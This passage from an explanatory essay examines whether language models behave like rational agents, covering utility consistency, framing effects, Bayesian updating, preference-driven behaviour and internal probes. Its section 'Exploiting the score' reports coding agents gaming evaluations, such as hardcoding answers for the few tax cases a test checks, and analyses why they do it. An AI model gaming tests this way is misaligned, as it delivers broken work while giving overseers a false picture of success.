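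The number of rankings varied a lot between models and tasks. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the dilemmas. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain because the method was less accurate in trials with five rankings. Some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where there is a correct answer. Several rankings therefore do not always indicate several sets of values, and may sometimes reflect patchy knowledge.

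The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A single ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still fail a test that is sensitive to small, systematic exceptions. Chawla and colleagues also used fairly small models, and Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models are more consistent.

A larger concern is that the way a question is presented can change a model's answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, varying the order and labels of the options. Relabelling the options made almost no difference to most models at some time horizons, but several families of models were less stable at others. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can conceal this problem, because a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between every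 pair of outcomes.

Context also affects what models choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to choose between ordinary and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. A person with stable preferences might well spend more on a special treat. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account also made the premium choice 36% more likely, which is harder to justify because the money buys the same things either way.

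A related difficulty affects the assistance games described in the previous section. Some developers now use language models to turn a person's description of their tastes into utilities for another program. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested this with items offered at listed prices and found that the models' preference judgments were not self-consistent.

A utility function is a good summary of how large language models answer forced-choice questions in a single format. There is much weaker evidence that one function covers different formats and contexts.

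### Do they update beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

A rational agent also needs consistent beliefs. Researchers can test a model's consistency even when nobody knows the right answer, by prompting it for its starting probability for a claim, the likelihood of some evidence, and its new probability given that evidence. Suppose the model's answers give the claim a 20% chance and make the evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Its new probability should then be about 43%, so an answer of 60% would be inconsistent with its earlier answers.

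Models have improved on such tests. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. But some tests are too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) concluded that GPT-4o and Claude performed such a task accurately, despite statistically significant deviations from Bayes' rule. In one of its studies, over 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning that the model treated the evidence as impossible under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then makes the other hypothesis certain, so the models had little opportunity to make a mistake.

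*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) set a harder task. Models had to identify a hidden answer by running a series of experiments, as in twenty questions, and report their beliefs along the way. The paper compared them with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The models came from several families and release years, and none updated accurately. By the end, the program gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points higher than any model did.

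All the models did much better in the twenty-questions task when they could reason at length before answering. They usually wrote out Bayes' rule correctly but then made arithmetic mistakes. An agent with a calculator might avoid many of these mistakes, so this may be a weakness of the unaided model more than of the complete agent.

The stronger models were also mostly consistent within a conversation but often inconsistent between conversations. For example, the probabilities a model gave for all the possible answers might not add up to 1 if the researchers asked about each answer in a separate conversation. An agent whose harness starts new conversations for parts of a task may therefore act on incompatible beliefs in different parts.

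*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between models' changes of belief and the changes Bayes' rule required. Updating was approximately Bayesian at first but deteriorated as the interaction continued. Even the early result doesn't show that models changed their beliefs by the right amount, because a model that moved every belief exactly half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

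Another test is whether a model's beliefs drift in a predictable direction. If you think there is a 60% chance of rain, you can't also expect that reading the forecast will leave you, on average, 70% sure, because you should then be 70% sure already. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports earlier findings that modern language models break this rule in controlled experiments. On the whole, Bayes' rule is a fair first approximation of how capable models update their beliefs on short problems, but a poor one on the long tasks that agents do.

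### Do preferences predict what they do?

If the fitted utilities function like an agent's goals, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models. They first repeated the forced-choice method, using outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and confirmed that the answers were consistent. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

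They then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
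| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference, although the other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice. In the third row, describing a better writer produced better writing, as the simulator view would lead us to expect. The fourth row suggests that training has given the models a tendency to do worse work for harmful causes, and that this tendency affects more than their answers to forced choices.

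This is strong evidence against treating the utilities as general motives, but the sponsor was imaginary, and a model might have responded differently to consequences of its own actions. Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested several kinds in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

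Some evidence points the other way. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models a multi-step task that led to a donation, and found that how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Preferences may affect persistence but not writing quality, or a donation at the end of a task may matter more than a prize in a competition.

Games test prediction more directly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from direct questions, then used them to predict choices in the final round of several games. In a final round, a player has no later moves to plan for, so poor foresight can't explain a wrong prediction. The most consistent mismatch between the estimated preferences and the choices concerned the language model's own payoff, which economists' simplest models assume a player maximizes.

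A model's decisions may be a better guide to its utilities than its answers to questions about preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate what relative weights on the possible errors would justify that decision. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the model as the agent being observed. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill and recommends treatment, missing the illness must, by its weighting, be more than four times as bad as treating a healthy person. If it advises against treatment for a similar patient at 30%, the ratio must be below about 2.3, so no single set of weights fits both decisions.

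### Exploiting the score

Like Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, a language-model agent that writes software can sometimes raise its score without doing its job. If the test for a program that calculates tax checks only three purchases, the agent can write code that returns the right tax for those three and the wrong tax for all others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

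The rational-agent model explains such behaviour easily. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tests by honest work and would pass 95% if it knew what the scorer checked. That knowledge would raise its score by 35 percentage points, so an agent that maximizes its score should spend time getting it.

But other explanations also fit. Training may have rewarded inspecting tests, so the agent does it whether or not it helps. The prompt may have made the score the goal. Or the text may resemble puzzles and hacking contests, and the network may be continuing it as a contestant would.

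These explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that maximizes its score should stop investigating the scorer when the information is useless or takes too much effort to get, and should look for new methods when someone blocks the old one. A habit should persist even when it no longer raises the score, and may disappear in an unfamiliar setting. If the prompt is responsible, telling the agent that the score doesn't matter should change its behavior a lot. A single case of exploitation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so although it shows that the danger described in 1995 is real, it doesn't show that the agent has a utility function.

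### What happens inside the network?

Even if a utility function predicted everything an agent did, the agent's neural network might not calculate utilities. Russell and Norvig made a similar point about their own agents and the performance measure.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models using linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from the activity of a network's units. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers. So we can work out these models' preferences from their internal activity.

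This does not show that the networks use that information as a utility. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a study of preferences over 10,000 tasks, describes the problem. If a network represents whether a task is a maths problem and also tends to choose maths problems, a probe could predict its choices just by detecting maths. Researchers can test for this by changing the context so that the network avoids maths. A probe that had detected only the subject would then make wrong predictions, while one that had detected something like value should still predict the choices correctly.

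A representation could pass this test without affecting the agent's decisions, just as a thermometer can track a room's temperature without controlling the heating. To show that the representation works as a utility, researchers also need to alter it inside the network and check that the agent's decisions change as expected-utility theory predicts, across tasks that have little else in common. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about mechanism.

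The text that models write before they answer gives clearer evidence of calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a model that wrote out Bayes' rule and worked through the numbers was reasoning probabilistically, much as a student does on paper. Shortliffe and Buchanan would have recognised this as an explanation a doctor could check, although a model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer.
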